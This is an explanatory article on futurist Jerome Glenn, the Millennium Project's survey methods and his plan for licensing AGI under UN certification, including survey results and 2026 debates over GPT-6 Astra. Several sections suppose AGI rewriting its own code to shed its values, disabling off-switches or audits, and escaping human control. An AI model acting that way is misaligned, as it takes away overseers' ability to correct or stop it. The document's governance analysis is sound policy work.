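# Jerome Glenn, the Millennium Project and the case for licensing artificial general intelligence

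## Who is Jerome Glenn, and how does the Millennium Project work?

Jerome C. Glenn is an American futurist who co-founded the Millennium Project, a think tank in Washington, in 1996 and still runs it. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs its own regulation, with governments licensing it and a United Nations agency certifying how they do so. He defines AGI as AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel problems about as well as humans or better. He thinks negotiations cannot wait until AGI exists, and in *Work Must Begin Today on Forging International Agreements on Global Governance*, Glenn (2026) again called for them to start now.

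Glenn works in futures research, which systematically studies possible futures to inform present decisions, using methods such as expert surveys and scenarios. Its practitioners mostly set out several possible outcomes and ask which choices lead to each, rather than trying to predict one. Glenn has worked this way for more than fifty years, and his case about AGI uses the same methods.

### A career in futures research

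Most of this account of Glenn's career comes from biographies published by Glenn, his organisation or bodies that have honoured him. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Jerome C. Glenn* gives the most dates. The foundation is a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, and it gave Glenn an award in 2022.

Glenn earned a philosophy degree at American University in 1968 and spent two years in Malawi as a Peace Corps volunteer, working on tuberculosis and leprosy programmes. In 1971 he finished a master's degree in how to teach about the future at what is now Antioch University New England. He then taught futures research at the University of Massachusetts while studying for a doctorate in the subject, but left without completing his dissertation.

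Glenn created the futures wheel, his best-known invention, in 1972. A group writes a possible event in the middle of a sheet of paper, draws spokes to its direct consequences, and then draws more spokes from each of those to its own consequences. If a city made its buses free, for example, the direct consequences might be more passengers, no fare income and fewer car trips. More passengers could lead to crowding and a shortage of drivers, while fewer car trips could leave car parks empty, and the city might sell the land for housing. The exercise prompts people to think beyond the first effect that comes to mind. However, it does not estimate how likely each consequence is or when it would happen, and it is limited to consequences that someone in the group can think of.

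From 1973 to 1975 Glenn coordinated conferences for the Committee for the Future, a citizens' group that brought together people from different walks of life to look for common goals. In 1975 he became a founding partner of the Future Options Room, an early futures consulting firm. Its board included the *Future Shock* author Alvin Toffler, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, and Theodore Gordon, with whom Glenn later started the Millennium Project.

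From 1981 to 1985 Glenn was deputy director of Partnership for Productivity International, which promoted small businesses in poorer countries. In 1983 he founded CARINET, a computer network for the developing world. According to the World Academy of Art and Science's *Jerome Glenn*, he was instrumental in bringing packet switching to 29 developing countries. Packet switching cuts data into small blocks that can share a line with other traffic, which costs far less than holding a telephone connection open. From 1988 to 2007 he ran the American Council for the United Nations University, which linked the UN's research university in Tokyo with the United States.

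The Millennium Project's *Jerome C. Glenn* describes him as instrumental in banning the fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) in SALT II, the 1979 US-Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's biography, he helped to craft the relevant section. US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained the weapon in remarks held by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025). An ordinary intercontinental missile follows an arc that peaks about 800 miles up, while a FOBS launch puts the weapon into an orbit about 100 miles high. A rocket then slows the weapon so that it drops out of orbit, generally before it has circled the earth once.

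Article IX of the treaty bans fractional orbital missiles, as the summary in NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)* shows. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, a declassified draft of November 1975, partly records how the clause came about. On 5 August 1975 the American delegation proposed language on orbital weapons on condition that the ban extend to FOBS. On 29 August the Soviet side added fractional orbital missiles to its own wording, and its negotiators confirmed that the phrase meant the same as FOBS.

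But the draft records the two delegations' proposal without naming their advisers, so it neither confirms nor refutes Glenn's part. His role has no known confirmation outside the biographies. Going by the dates, if Glenn helped persuade Washington to seek the ban, he did so by the summer of 1975, around the time he moved from the Committee for the Future to the consulting firm. He could have worked on the wording later, since the treaty was not signed for another four years.

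### From feasibility study to network

Gordon, the other founder, was already known for his work on expert surveys and cross-impact analysis, which estimates how one future event changes the odds of another. In 1992 he and Glenn began a feasibility study for a permanent, worldwide futures research body. According to The Millennium Project, more than 200 futurists and scholars from about 50 countries took part. The US Environmental Protection Agency paid for the first phase, in which the organisers found and linked futurists and ran a trial on population and the environment. The UN Development Programme then funded reports on research methods and on Africa's long-range problems. UNESCO funded the last phase, which ended with a report in 1995.

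The Millennium Project began in 1996 within the American Council for the United Nations University, which Glenn then directed. It moved to the World Federation of United Nations Associations in 2007 and became an independent non-profit in 2009. Both former host associations support the UN's work but are not part of the UN.

The Millennium Project is organised into Nodes, groups of people and institutions that each represent it in one country or region. In *Frontiers of the Future*, a set of slides for the US National Intelligence Council, Gordon (2003) counted 19 Nodes and 1,500 participants. The Project's tax filing for 2012 reported 40 Nodes and over 2,500 people, and the organisation now reports 72 Nodes and over 4,500 people. The participant figures are running totals of everyone who has ever contributed, not the size of a standing panel.

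In a typical study, according to The Millennium Project, the Washington office leads the research, while each Node identifies experts in its region, translates the questionnaire where necessary and may hold a workshop. Participants give their judgements and reasons, usually online. Staff then summarise the answers and, in many studies, write scenarios, which are stories of how events might unfold. The Millennium Project (2026) traces its practice of writing a baseline scenario, a better one and a worse one to Herman Kahn.

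Much of this material goes into *State of the Future*, a report that has gone through twenty editions. The report is organised around 15 Global Challenges, including clean water and transnational organised crime. A companion index combines ten-year trends into one measure of whether the world is getting better or worse. The Project also publishes *Futures Research Methodology*, a 1,300-page handbook of 37 methods.

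Recruiting through Nodes gets answers from countries that a survey run from Washington would probably miss. However, the sample is not random, because the Nodes choose whom to invite and people interested in the subject are more likely to reply. The share of experts who favour a policy in a Millennium Project study is therefore the share of those who answered, and cannot be generalised to a whole profession.

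### Who pays

The Millennium Project's *Current and Previous Sponsors* lists governments, companies, foundations and UN bodies, but does not give amounts. The US Army Environmental Policy Institute was a sponsor from 1996 to 2011. Other sponsors include Deloitte & Touche, General Motors, Monsanto, the Rockefeller Foundation, NATO and the court of the Amir of Kuwait. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gave support in 2022. The Dubai Future Foundation's entry (2023 to 2027) is the only dated one that runs past 2023.

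Tax records show that the Millennium Project operates on small sums. According to its 2012 filing, republished on the website Siviq, the Project took in $140,525 and spent $326,819. It had two employees and paid Glenn $50,000 that year for working forty hours a week. Its largest contract was $33,600 for a course in Azerbaijan, and book sales brought in about half that. Two years earlier, its yearly support was $876,415. By 2019, according to Cause IQ's *Millennium Project Corporation*, revenue had fallen to $24,880, including $337 in donations. For 2021 to 2023, the Project filed only the electronic postcard, which US tax rules reserve for charities that normally receive no more than $50,000 a year.

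These figures exclude help in kind, such as a Polish foresight firm's hosting of the website, and whatever the Nodes' host institutions spend. The network reports 72 Nodes but has been running on a central budget smaller than one professional salary, so most of the labour must be unpaid or paid for by other organisations. No sponsor of that period looks large enough to buy the conclusions, but there is also little money for routine survey work, such as following up with people who did not reply.

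### Real-Time Delphi

Most of these studies use a survey method based on Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In a conventional Delphi, experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The organisers work out the middle of the range of replies, summarise the reasons, and send that summary back with the same questions. The experts may then change their answers, and two or three more rounds can follow. Anonymity keeps a famous or loud participant from dominating, while the feedback lets the other experts see a good argument. The process can be slow because every round can take weeks, and people drop out along the way.

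Gordon and the software researcher Adam Pease described a version without rounds in 2006. In a Real-Time Delphi:

1. The organisers put the questions online and set a deadline.
2. A participant logs in and sees, beside each question, the group's current average or median and the reasons others have given.
3. The participant enters an answer and may add reasons. In some versions the software flags an answer far from the group's and asks for an explanation.
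4. The group figures update at once, so the next visitor sees them with the new answer included.
5. Everyone may return and revise until the deadline, when the last set of answers becomes the result.

A study can therefore finish in weeks, or days if necessary, and participants in many time zones never need to be online together. The drawback is that they do not all see the same information. Someone who answers on the first day sees almost no group opinion, while a late arrival sees a settled average and may drift towards it. For participants who log in once and never return, the Delphi is effectively just a questionnaire.

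In 2011, Tobias Gnatzy and colleagues compared a real-time Delphi with a conventional one and found no significant difference in the final answers. The change of format therefore seems not to alter the results, but both formats could still produce wrong forecasts, and nobody can yet check those about 2050. Agreement among participants is also weak evidence of accuracy by itself, since this kind of feedback tends to pull answers together whether or not the group knows anything about the subject.

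Glenn prefers such exchanges to prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so that the price serves as an estimate of its probability. In 2011 he objected that these markets lack feedback loops and so fall short of what he calls collective intelligence. He is partly right, because Delphi participants can read the arguments, while a price shows only how confident traders are. But markets do have feedback, since traders respond to the price and those who were right are paid once the outcome is known. A Delphi on the distant future lacks this second kind of feedback. Still, a structured survey is better suited to a question like how governments should license a technology, because no outcome could settle a market on it.

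### How AI entered the work

AI became one of Glenn's main subjects through his work on the future of jobs. For its study Work/Technology 2050, the Millennium Project ran nine Real-Time Delphis between 2015 and 2017, then held 30 national workshops on what governments should do about automation. The final report contained three scenarios: a mixed future, one of political and economic turmoil, and one in which machines do most of the necessary work and people are free to develop themselves, which Glenn calls a self-actualization economy. By December 2022, when he was the guest on London Futurists' *Governing the transition to AGI, with Jerome Glenn* (2022), the Project had started work on how the world might govern the transition from today's AI to AGI.

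The European Commission had contracted Glenn to write about AGI to help plan its research programme for 2025 to 2027. *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* argues that governments had agreed principles for the narrow AI of the day but had paid little attention to what Glenn calls the initial conditions of AGI, meaning the values and safeguards in it from the start. He wrote that those conditions will determine whether any later superintelligence benefits humanity. He argued that work on a treaty had to begin before anyone knew when AGI would arrive, because the treaty and a body to enforce it might take ten, twenty or more years to set up, and some experts thought AGI possible within ten to twenty.

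His suggested conditions included continuous auditing, an off-switch that the system cannot disable, and a log of changes to the neural network, like an aircraft's flight recorder. The paper also drew on his older methods, writing scenarios and consulting experts. In one scenario, AGI develops alongside humanity under international agreements. In another, people merge with it through brain implants. In the third, countries, companies and criminals race to build it, and a hastily written treaty has no powers of enforcement. Glenn attached a long list of questions about governance that he thought experts should be asked. In 2023 the Millennium Project published the views of 55 AGI specialists on such questions, and in 2024 it ran a Real-Time Delphi on possible regulations with 229 participants.

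## What does Glenn mean by narrow, general and super AI?

Glenn thinks debates about AI get confused because people use one term for very different systems. In *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority* (2025), he divided AI into three kinds and argued that each needs its own national and international rules.

Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) includes tools with limited purposes, such as diagnosing cancer or driving a car. Glenn also counts generative AI as ANI, which covers systems that answer questions and produce text, software, pictures or music.

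Glenn uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that solves problems autonomously, at human level or better. This is the kind of AI he wants governments to license. It could reason abstractly and edit its own code to become more and more intelligent. In Glenn's example, an AGI given an objective could search data sources, phone people, and rewrite its code to gain an ability it lacked.

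Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would set its own goals and act beyond human control and understanding. Glenn expects it to be smarter than AGI, and probably smarter than all of humanity combined.

Glenn places the agents and general-purpose systems that were becoming popular in 2025 in a grey area between narrow and general AI. Such an agent can break a question into steps, adapt its answer to the user's past behaviour and ask for more information if the result falls short.

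Glenn compares the three kinds to stages of growing up. ANI is like a young child, whose parents decide what it wears, what it eats and when it sleeps. AGI is like a teenager, whom parents can only partly control, and ASI is like an adult, whom they can't control at all. Glenn therefore thinks humanity should concentrate on the transition from ANI to AGI, just as parents who want to raise a good adult have to concentrate on the transition from childhood to adolescence.

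### The argument for acting before AGI

Glenn reasons that people may be unable to directly control how ASI emerges or behaves. But ASI will probably grow out of AGI, so how people build and govern AGI is likely to shape ASI. Since treaties are slow, he argues that governments must start on the rules before AGI exists.

Glenn defines ASI as AI beyond human control, so the claim that nobody can control ASI is true by definition. It does not show that every system far more intelligent than people would escape human control. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that human control must last forever, but this is an aim and not evidence that it can be done. Glenn's argument requires only a serious chance of losing control. In his paper for the European Commission, from about early 2023, he accepted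 that ASI might follow AGI almost immediately, years later or never.

It is harder to show that AGI's starting conditions will shape ASI. Unlike a teenager, who cannot rewrite their own brain, an AGI in Glenn's sense can edit its own code and might remove the values it started with. Glenn partly anticipated this and wanted continuous audits because the code would keep changing. The same paper says in one place that the initial conditions will determine whether ASI benefits humanity, and in another that they will "determine or at least influence" it, which is a weaker claim and much easier to defend.

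In one of the paper's scenarios, ASI emerges unnoticed from many AGIs interacting with each other, with people and with connected devices. The parenting comparison is little help here because there is no single child to bring up. Careful work by one developer might achieve little if others released badly designed systems. The scenario strengthens Glenn's case for international rules, but even designing each AGI well might not be enough.

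Some critics call new UN bodies premature because nobody has established what the existing agencies cannot do. Glenn replies that the race to build AGI continues in the meantime. But treaties are slow, which is a problem for his own plan. If an agreement takes ten years or more, as he has written, and AGI arrives within five, negotiations that start today will finish too late.

David Wood, a futurist who helped write the questions for Glenn's expert study, now argues that pausing work that could lead to self-improving AGI should take priority over governing AGI as it arrives. He makes this argument in *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (2025), on his blog, dw2. Glenn instead asks politicians to act faster than they ever have.

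### How the scheme changed

Glenn has changed the boundaries between his categories as the technology has changed. In the paper for the European Commission, he described narrow AI as software with a single purpose. ChatGPT did not fit that description, so he put it in the grey area, along with DeepMind's Gato, which could perform 604 tasks, from captioning images to stacking blocks with a robot arm. By July 2023 he was calling ChatGPT and GPT-4 narrow, according to *Securing Our Future* (2023), a blog post about his letter to the *Washington Post*. In the 2025 essay, he classed all generative AI as narrow and put agents in the grey area.

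Glenn's scale runs in a single line from narrow to general to super, so it has no obvious place for a system that is general but not very capable. "Narrow" is an odd word for a chatbot that can discuss almost anything. In September 2026 Musser explained in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that such models were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

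His next version came closer to providing one. In a briefing for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, an association of the Assembly's former presidents, Glenn, in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), divided AGI into three stages:

- Early AGI equals or surpasses human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks. Glenn noted that, by this definition, some say AGI already exists.
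- Mid AGI can rewrite its own code and keep improving itself. He thought this possible in two to five years and warned that, without regulation, people might be unable to turn it off.
- Later AGI is the transition to ASI. Some believe that ASI will emerge from interactions among millions of AGI agents.

In his 2025 essay, Glenn included code editing in his definition of AGI. Under the scheme in his 2026 briefing, a system can be AGI without it. The change brings him closer to common usage, but it also means that a law based on the briefing would cover more systems than one based on the essay.

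The briefing also has a slide on when to shut a system down, which Glenn credits to Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman. The slide's threshold is a system that can improve itself by rewriting its own code, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously, all without human involvement. Suleyman had singled out self-modifying code in an interview with Marketplace (2023), because it takes a human out of the loop. In Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI chief warns future systems may need "military-grade intervention"*, he warns that in five to ten years, a system with all four abilities would be so powerful that stopping it would take military-grade force.

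Waiting to shut a system down until it meets all four conditions on the list could be too late, unless developers had built in the tamper-proof off-switch that Glenn proposed in the European Commission paper. One of the conditions is that the system can rewrite its own code, and Glenn thinks an unregulated system with that ability might already be impossible to turn off.

Glenn went further in a July 2026 interview, arguing that there were already signs of emerging ASI and that little time was left to act, according to *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society* (Di Berardo, 2026). Di Berardo's summary does not name the signs. The claim is hard to reconcile with Glenn's briefing two months earlier, which put even mid AGI two to five years away, unless he meant early warnings rather than ASI itself. His organisation still treats AGI's main effects as yet to come.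 In December it was recruiting experts for a Real-Time Delphi on how AGI might affect social coherence by 2035, according to *Deadline extended* (Di Berardo, 2026).

### When Glenn expects AGI

Glenn often quotes other people's dates, so the table separates his own forecasts from theirs. The 2025 forecast in his own words comes from the introduction to his book on AGI governance, which Wood's blog quotes. The August 2026 forecast comes from a press release by The Millennium Project (2026) for a report on which he was lead author. He is not known to have published a date of his own in 2021 or 2024.

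| Date | Glenn's own forecast | Forecasts he relayed |
|---|---|---|
| About early 2023 | AGI is likely to take ten more years | Some experts: before 2030. Others: many years away, or never |
| July 2023 | AGI could emerge in five to ten years | |
| 2025 | Most readers will live with a superior artificial intelligence "within a few years" | Many experts: AGI within five years. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt: three to five years |
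| May 2026 | Self-rewriting AGI could come in two to five years | Some: early AGI is already here. OpenAI chief Sam Altman: AGI by 2028. Elon Musk: superintelligence by 2030 |
| August 2026 | Several AIs more capable than people may exist within the next few years | |

Glenn's expected date for AGI has moved closer. His early 2023 estimate of ten years pointed to 2033, while the May 2026 briefing points to between 2028 and 2031 for AGI that can rewrite its own code. None of these periods has ended, so events have not yet proved him wrong. But most of the forecasts say only that something "could" or "may" happen, so they would not be wrong even if it didn't. The early 2023 estimate is the firmest, and it looks too slow if AGI means broad human-level ability, because less than four years later prominent people in the industry were announcing that it had arrived.

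### Has AGI arrived?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He was less definite in the Stratechery interview, where he called the definition "blurry" and said that the threshold might fall at the previous model, Astra or the next one. Three days after the release, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived with Astra (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026).

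Huang had already made the claim in March, before Astra existed. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him about AI that could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, a test that Fortune (2026) called very unusual. Brockman and Huang also have a commercial interest in the answer, since Brockman's company sells Astra and Huang's makes the chips used to train it.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man's September statement defined AGI or named a test for it. The society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, assessed Astra against tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. It concluded that no test is generally accepted and that Astra had not taken some of those proposed. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a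 mathematics benchmark, but 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam.

One of the strongest results came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. A player must explore, work out the goal and plan a solution. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. With that software, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize, which runs the test, does not call Astra AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and the games are much simpler than the real world.

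Other researchers had their own doubts. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at something trivial for an eight-year-old. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI and wrote the foreword to Glenn's book, had been using Astra. He told Musser that it worked faster than he did but lacked a creative spark and did nothing he could not do himself.

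Astra comes much closer to meeting the definition used by the AGI Panel that Glenn chaired for the Council of Presidents. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) defines AGI as systems that match or surpass human intelligence across a broad range of tasks. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* similarly refers to most cognitive domains. Neither mentions self-rewriting code. Astra has a good claim to be AGI on the panel's wording, and Walsh's eight-year-old example would not refute it, because a system can fail at some easy things and still match people across a broad range.

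If AGI must rewrite its own code, the answer changes and depends on what counts as rewriting. Most of a language model's abilities are stored in billions of numbers set during training, rather than in code it could edit. Astra can write itself new tools. In one ARC Prize trial, it built a maze solver for a game, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols. OpenAI also gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training. The tools resemble Glenn's example of an AGI that adds abilities as it needs them, but neither the tools nor the supervision amounts to a model that continually makes itself more intelligent without people. ARC Prize is still exploring how to test for that.

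### What the definition would mean for a law

These differences would have legal consequences if AGI had its own rules. Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* reported on a letter that asked the General Assembly's president for a special session on AGI and proposed a UN convention with separate sections for ANI and AGI. Under the panel's definition, Astra could fall into the AGI section now, and its developer might need a licence. Under the 2025 essay's definition, it would probably stay in the ANI section, along with cancer-detection software.

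The broad definition could cover products that millions of people already use, and regulators would have to decide how many tasks make a "broad range". A developer could try to avoid the code-rewriting test, which sounds more precise, by arguing that its model only writes tools or helps to train a successor. That test would also apply the strictest rules at the stage when Glenn fears people could lose the ability to switch a system off. A licensing law meant to take effect before then would need an earlier trigger, such as a set of test results.

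A law would also have to specify which system it was judging. OpenAI says an unreleased model, more capable than Astra, generated a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify the result. Outside experts had not yet examined it when the AGI Society wrote. The society treats the proposed proof as evidence of what OpenAI can build, but not of what Astra can do. A law that examined only released products could miss the more capable system.

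### Is AGI too vague to regulate?

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that the term AGI has no precise meaning and that people define it to suit their own interests. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a target of $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender also object that promises of AGI draw money and attention away from present problems and give politicians a reason to limit regulation. Information Age reported that even Altman has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

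One of Wood's readers argued that the line between better AI and AGI is hard to draw, so developers will probably keep improving AI until they cross it. Wood replied that a hard problem is no reason to give up. A stronger reply is that governments can regulate measurable abilities without agreeing on what AGI is. *A Definition of AGI*, for example, uses a well-educated adult as its standard and measures ten areas of cognition, including reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the main weaknesses. The four shutdown conditions could also become tests, although someone would have to decide how much autonomy or self-improvement was enough to meet them.

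This answers the charge that nobody can make AGI precise, but it makes Glenn's three categories less important, because the tests would supply the precision and the categories would mainly help to explain them. Glenn has a better answer to the political objection. Hanna and Bender criticise people who use AGI to argue for less regulation, while Glenn uses it to argue for more, and he shares their worry about a few companies gaining too much power. They could still reply that a separate campaign about AGI competes for attention with the harms AI does now.

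The vocabulary has since become more confusing. Landymore (2026) reports in *Trump Addresses United Nations* that President Trump told the UN on 22 September 2026 that all US documents would replace "artificial" with "super". The US government now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", including the cancer-detection tools and driverless cars that Glenn calls narrow.

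## How would AGI licensing work, and what did Glenn's experts think of it?

The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) contains the fullest version of Glenn's plan for national licences and UN certification. It lists duties for developers, governments, the UN and users but is not a draft law, so it leaves gaps that become obvious when one follows a single AI system through the plan.

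### One developer's path to a licence

Suppose a Canadian company has built an AGI to run hospitals. Licensing starts with an independent audit, in which the company must prove that the system is safe and aligned with recognised values, such as those published by UNESCO and the OECD. The auditors also check the training material for bias. The government verifies the company's security and staff vetting.

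Slides for The Millennium Project's *27th Anniversary Planning Committee Meeting* (2023) base the proof of safety on simulations that test whether the AGI keeps to those values. The Millennium Project's briefing sheet *AGI Background* (2024) calls for legislation under which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology would prepare such simulations. None of these documents specifies a pass mark or who chooses and pays the auditor.

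If the system passes, the Canadian government issues a licence. But by then the company has built the AGI, and some of the dangers Glenn fears could arise before anyone applies to use it. ACE Health Foundation quotes him as wanting licences for both development and use. A development licence would have to come before training, when there is no finished system to test, so it would need other criteria, such as the company's security or planned computing power. The Project's list has no separate procedure for development licences.

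The UN agency comes next, and its role is ambiguous. In one place, it certifies Canada's licensing procedures, which would mean reviewing the Canadian regulator and perhaps never dealing with the company. A small inspectorate might be enough for that. In another, the developer must prove safety before "UN certification of a national license", which suggests that the agency would approve each licence. That would make the UN a second regulator with a veto over every AGI. The AGI Panel that Glenn chaired later proposed international certification of "secure and trustworthy AGI", according to slides from The Millennium Project (2025), which sounds closer to approving individual systems.

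Once the hospital AGI is running, built-in software audits it continuously and reports to the national regulator, which is connected to the UN agency. If the AGI does something unexpected, the software pauses it and triggers an evaluation. The hospitals keep a log that lets investigators reconstruct any decision. Authorised third parties make unannounced inspections, and the UN agency can make random checks of the code, provided it protects the company's trade secrets.

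The list does not specify who would write the auditing software, or who would be liable if that software paused the AGI during an emergency. The software would also have to be protected from tampering by an AGI that can edit its own code.

Governments and the UN agency could intercept chip deliveries to serious repeat offenders and restrict their electricity. The list does not define a serious offence. It includes national liability laws but no fines or procedure for withdrawing a licence, so it provides few penalties between a failed inspection and restricted electricity.

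The rules in the Project's survey cover only non-military systems, so the same company would have needed no licence if it had built its AGI for the Canadian army. One participant expected AGI to emerge first from unregulated military research. Another saw a contradiction in trying to prevent an arms race by licensing civilian AGI.

### How the Project consulted its experts

The requirements came from a three-phase study. In the first phase, a steering committee wrote 22 questions on how AGI might emerge, what values it should have, and how to govern and control it. The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) presents the views of 55 people from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the EU and Russia. The Future of Life Institute and the Dubai Future Foundation paid for the work.

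The 55 include Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but many never spoke to the Project. According to The Millennium Project's slides, the team interviewed about 25 and "documented" another 30. Some of those 30 replied in writing, while for others the team collected statements already online. Altman's views, for example, came from YouTube and OpenAI's blog. The Millennium Project's August 2026 press release therefore wrongly refers to interviews with 55 leading thinkers.

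This method is a reasonable way to collect issues, which was the purpose of the first phase. It also brought out disagreement about when AGI might arrive. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it possible within a decade, while the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell expected it to take about two decades and possibly much longer. But the well-known people among the 55 did not necessarily endorse licensing, because a remark on a podcast does not show what the speaker would think of Glenn's plan.

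For the second phase, the team turned these views into 41 possible requirements and five models of global governance. It put them to a larger panel in a Real-Time Delphi that ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023.

Accounts of the size of this panel differ. The Millennium Project counted 338 people who signed in, from 65 countries, and 229 who gave at least one answer. It also wrote that 113 of the 338 answered nothing, which would leave 225. Di Berardo (2026), in *Insights on AGI at the XVI HSE International Academic Conference*, gives 225. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) gives 335, close to the number who signed in.

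The best figure for the size of the panel is 229. The Project reported it as a direct count, Wood repeated it in his dw2 review of Glenn's book, and the appendix to the 2024 report lists a little over 200 participants. The difference between 225 and 229 hardly matters, but 335 is too high by almost half because it includes people who only looked at the questions.

The Project's Nodes and other contacts recruited this self-selected panel. Among participants who stated a gender, 76% were male. Europeans made up 39% of the panel and Africans 3%. The names in the appendix include Russell, two science fiction authors and a planetarium employee. They also include Glenn, his co-founder Gordon and the Project's deputy director, Ibon Zugasti, so people who ran the study also voted in it.

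Glenn turned the first two phases into a book, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, which De Gruyter published in August 2025. De Gruyter advertises the book on its website as the thinking of "300 AGI experts". This is misleading, because the Millennium Project also deliberately invited diplomats, lawyers, philosophers and futurists, a mixture that suits a study of governance.

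### What the panel thought of the rules

Participants rated each requirement out of ten. The Project published the share who gave it a 9 or a 10. These are the items closest to the licensing process, along with the two most popular rules:

| Requirement | Share giving 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable the human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention | 75% |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI, never as a person | 74% |
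| The developer proves safety before UN certification | 57% |
| Built-in software pauses the AGI after an unexpected action and triggers an evaluation | 55% |
| Auditors check training material before licensing | 49% |
| Authorised third parties make unscheduled inspections | 47% |
| The UN agency has random access to the code | 40% |
| Countries have national AGI licensing procedures | 39% |
| Authorities can restrict chips and electricity for serious repeat offenders | 38% |
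| Built-in software connects every AGI to governance systems for real-time auditing | 29% |

The panel preferred rules about how an AGI behaves to the institutions that would enforce them. One participant rated the behavioural rules higher because they were clear and applied to the AGI itself. Wording also affected the ratings. Built-in software that pauses a misbehaving AGI got top marks from 55%, but a permanent connection to governance systems got them from only 29%. Some participants may have wanted the safety device without government surveillance, and one wrote that real-time monitoring would be very difficult in a democracy.

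The published 39% for national licensing excludes anyone who gave it an 8 as well as anyone who gave it a 1. The Project did not publish the other marks, so the remaining 61% of the panel cannot be assumed to have opposed the idea. Participants also used the scale differently. One liked the idea of UN software inside AGIs but gave it a 7 because it seemed unrealistic. Another gave a 10 to monitoring for signs of superintelligence mainly because a high score would encourage discussion of it.

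The survey also had no question on whether AGI should need a licence. Panellists rated what a UN agency should include when certifying national licensing, and "national AGI licensing procedures" was one of the items. An opponent of licensing could give low marks or write a comment, but could not vote for a different system in that question. The results are therefore better evidence of which safeguards the panel liked than of whether it supported Glenn's plan.

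His recommendations do not closely follow the votes either. The Project's executive summary includes the real-time connection to governments and a requirement that AGI be capable of compassion, though each got only 29%. The team had largely written the list of items before asking for opinions on it, and did not remove items for scoring low.

The answers are also almost three years old. The survey closed about nine months after OpenAI released GPT-4, when AGI was still hypothetical to nearly everyone taking part. The Project's new study, described in *AGI Impacts on Social Coherence by 2035*, does not cover licensing.

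### Five models of global governance

Participants rated the likely effectiveness of each model on a five-point scale. Between 179 and 190 people rated each one.

| Model | High or very high | 50/50 | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, businesses, academics and others, using narrow AI systems to monitor compliance | 51% | 30% | 20% |
| A UN AGI agency that shares functions with the UN's telecommunications and development agencies and the World Trade Organization | 47% | 29% | 24% |
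| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns, emerging from many developers | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres, with equal access for treaty members | 42% | 23% | 36% |
| A UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 33% | 26% |

No model won much confidence. The leading model had the support of 90 of the 179 participants (50.3%). The Project reported 51% because it added two percentages that it had already rounded. Even a random sample of this size would give each figure a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is best. Participants could also rate several models highly, and some models could be combined.

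The chip model, which Glenn credits in his slides to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, divided the panel most. More than a third expected it to work poorly. One participant argued that anyone with a high-end gaming computer could develop AI, and another thought the centres would attract hackers.

The proposal to split a UN agency into separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI ranked last, although it follows Glenn's categories. Several participants expected the two divisions to argue over borderline systems. In *Dateline*, a fictional account of how AI governance fails, Wood (2024) also blamed the distinction between narrow and general AI for leaving safety experts in separate camps.

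In the November 2023 slides, Glenn listed an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but thought it likely to be too static for AGI. He may be right, but the survey omitted this option, so the panel never rated it. When asked for their own ideas, participants suggested borrowing from nuclear controls, aviation, medicines and international technical standards.

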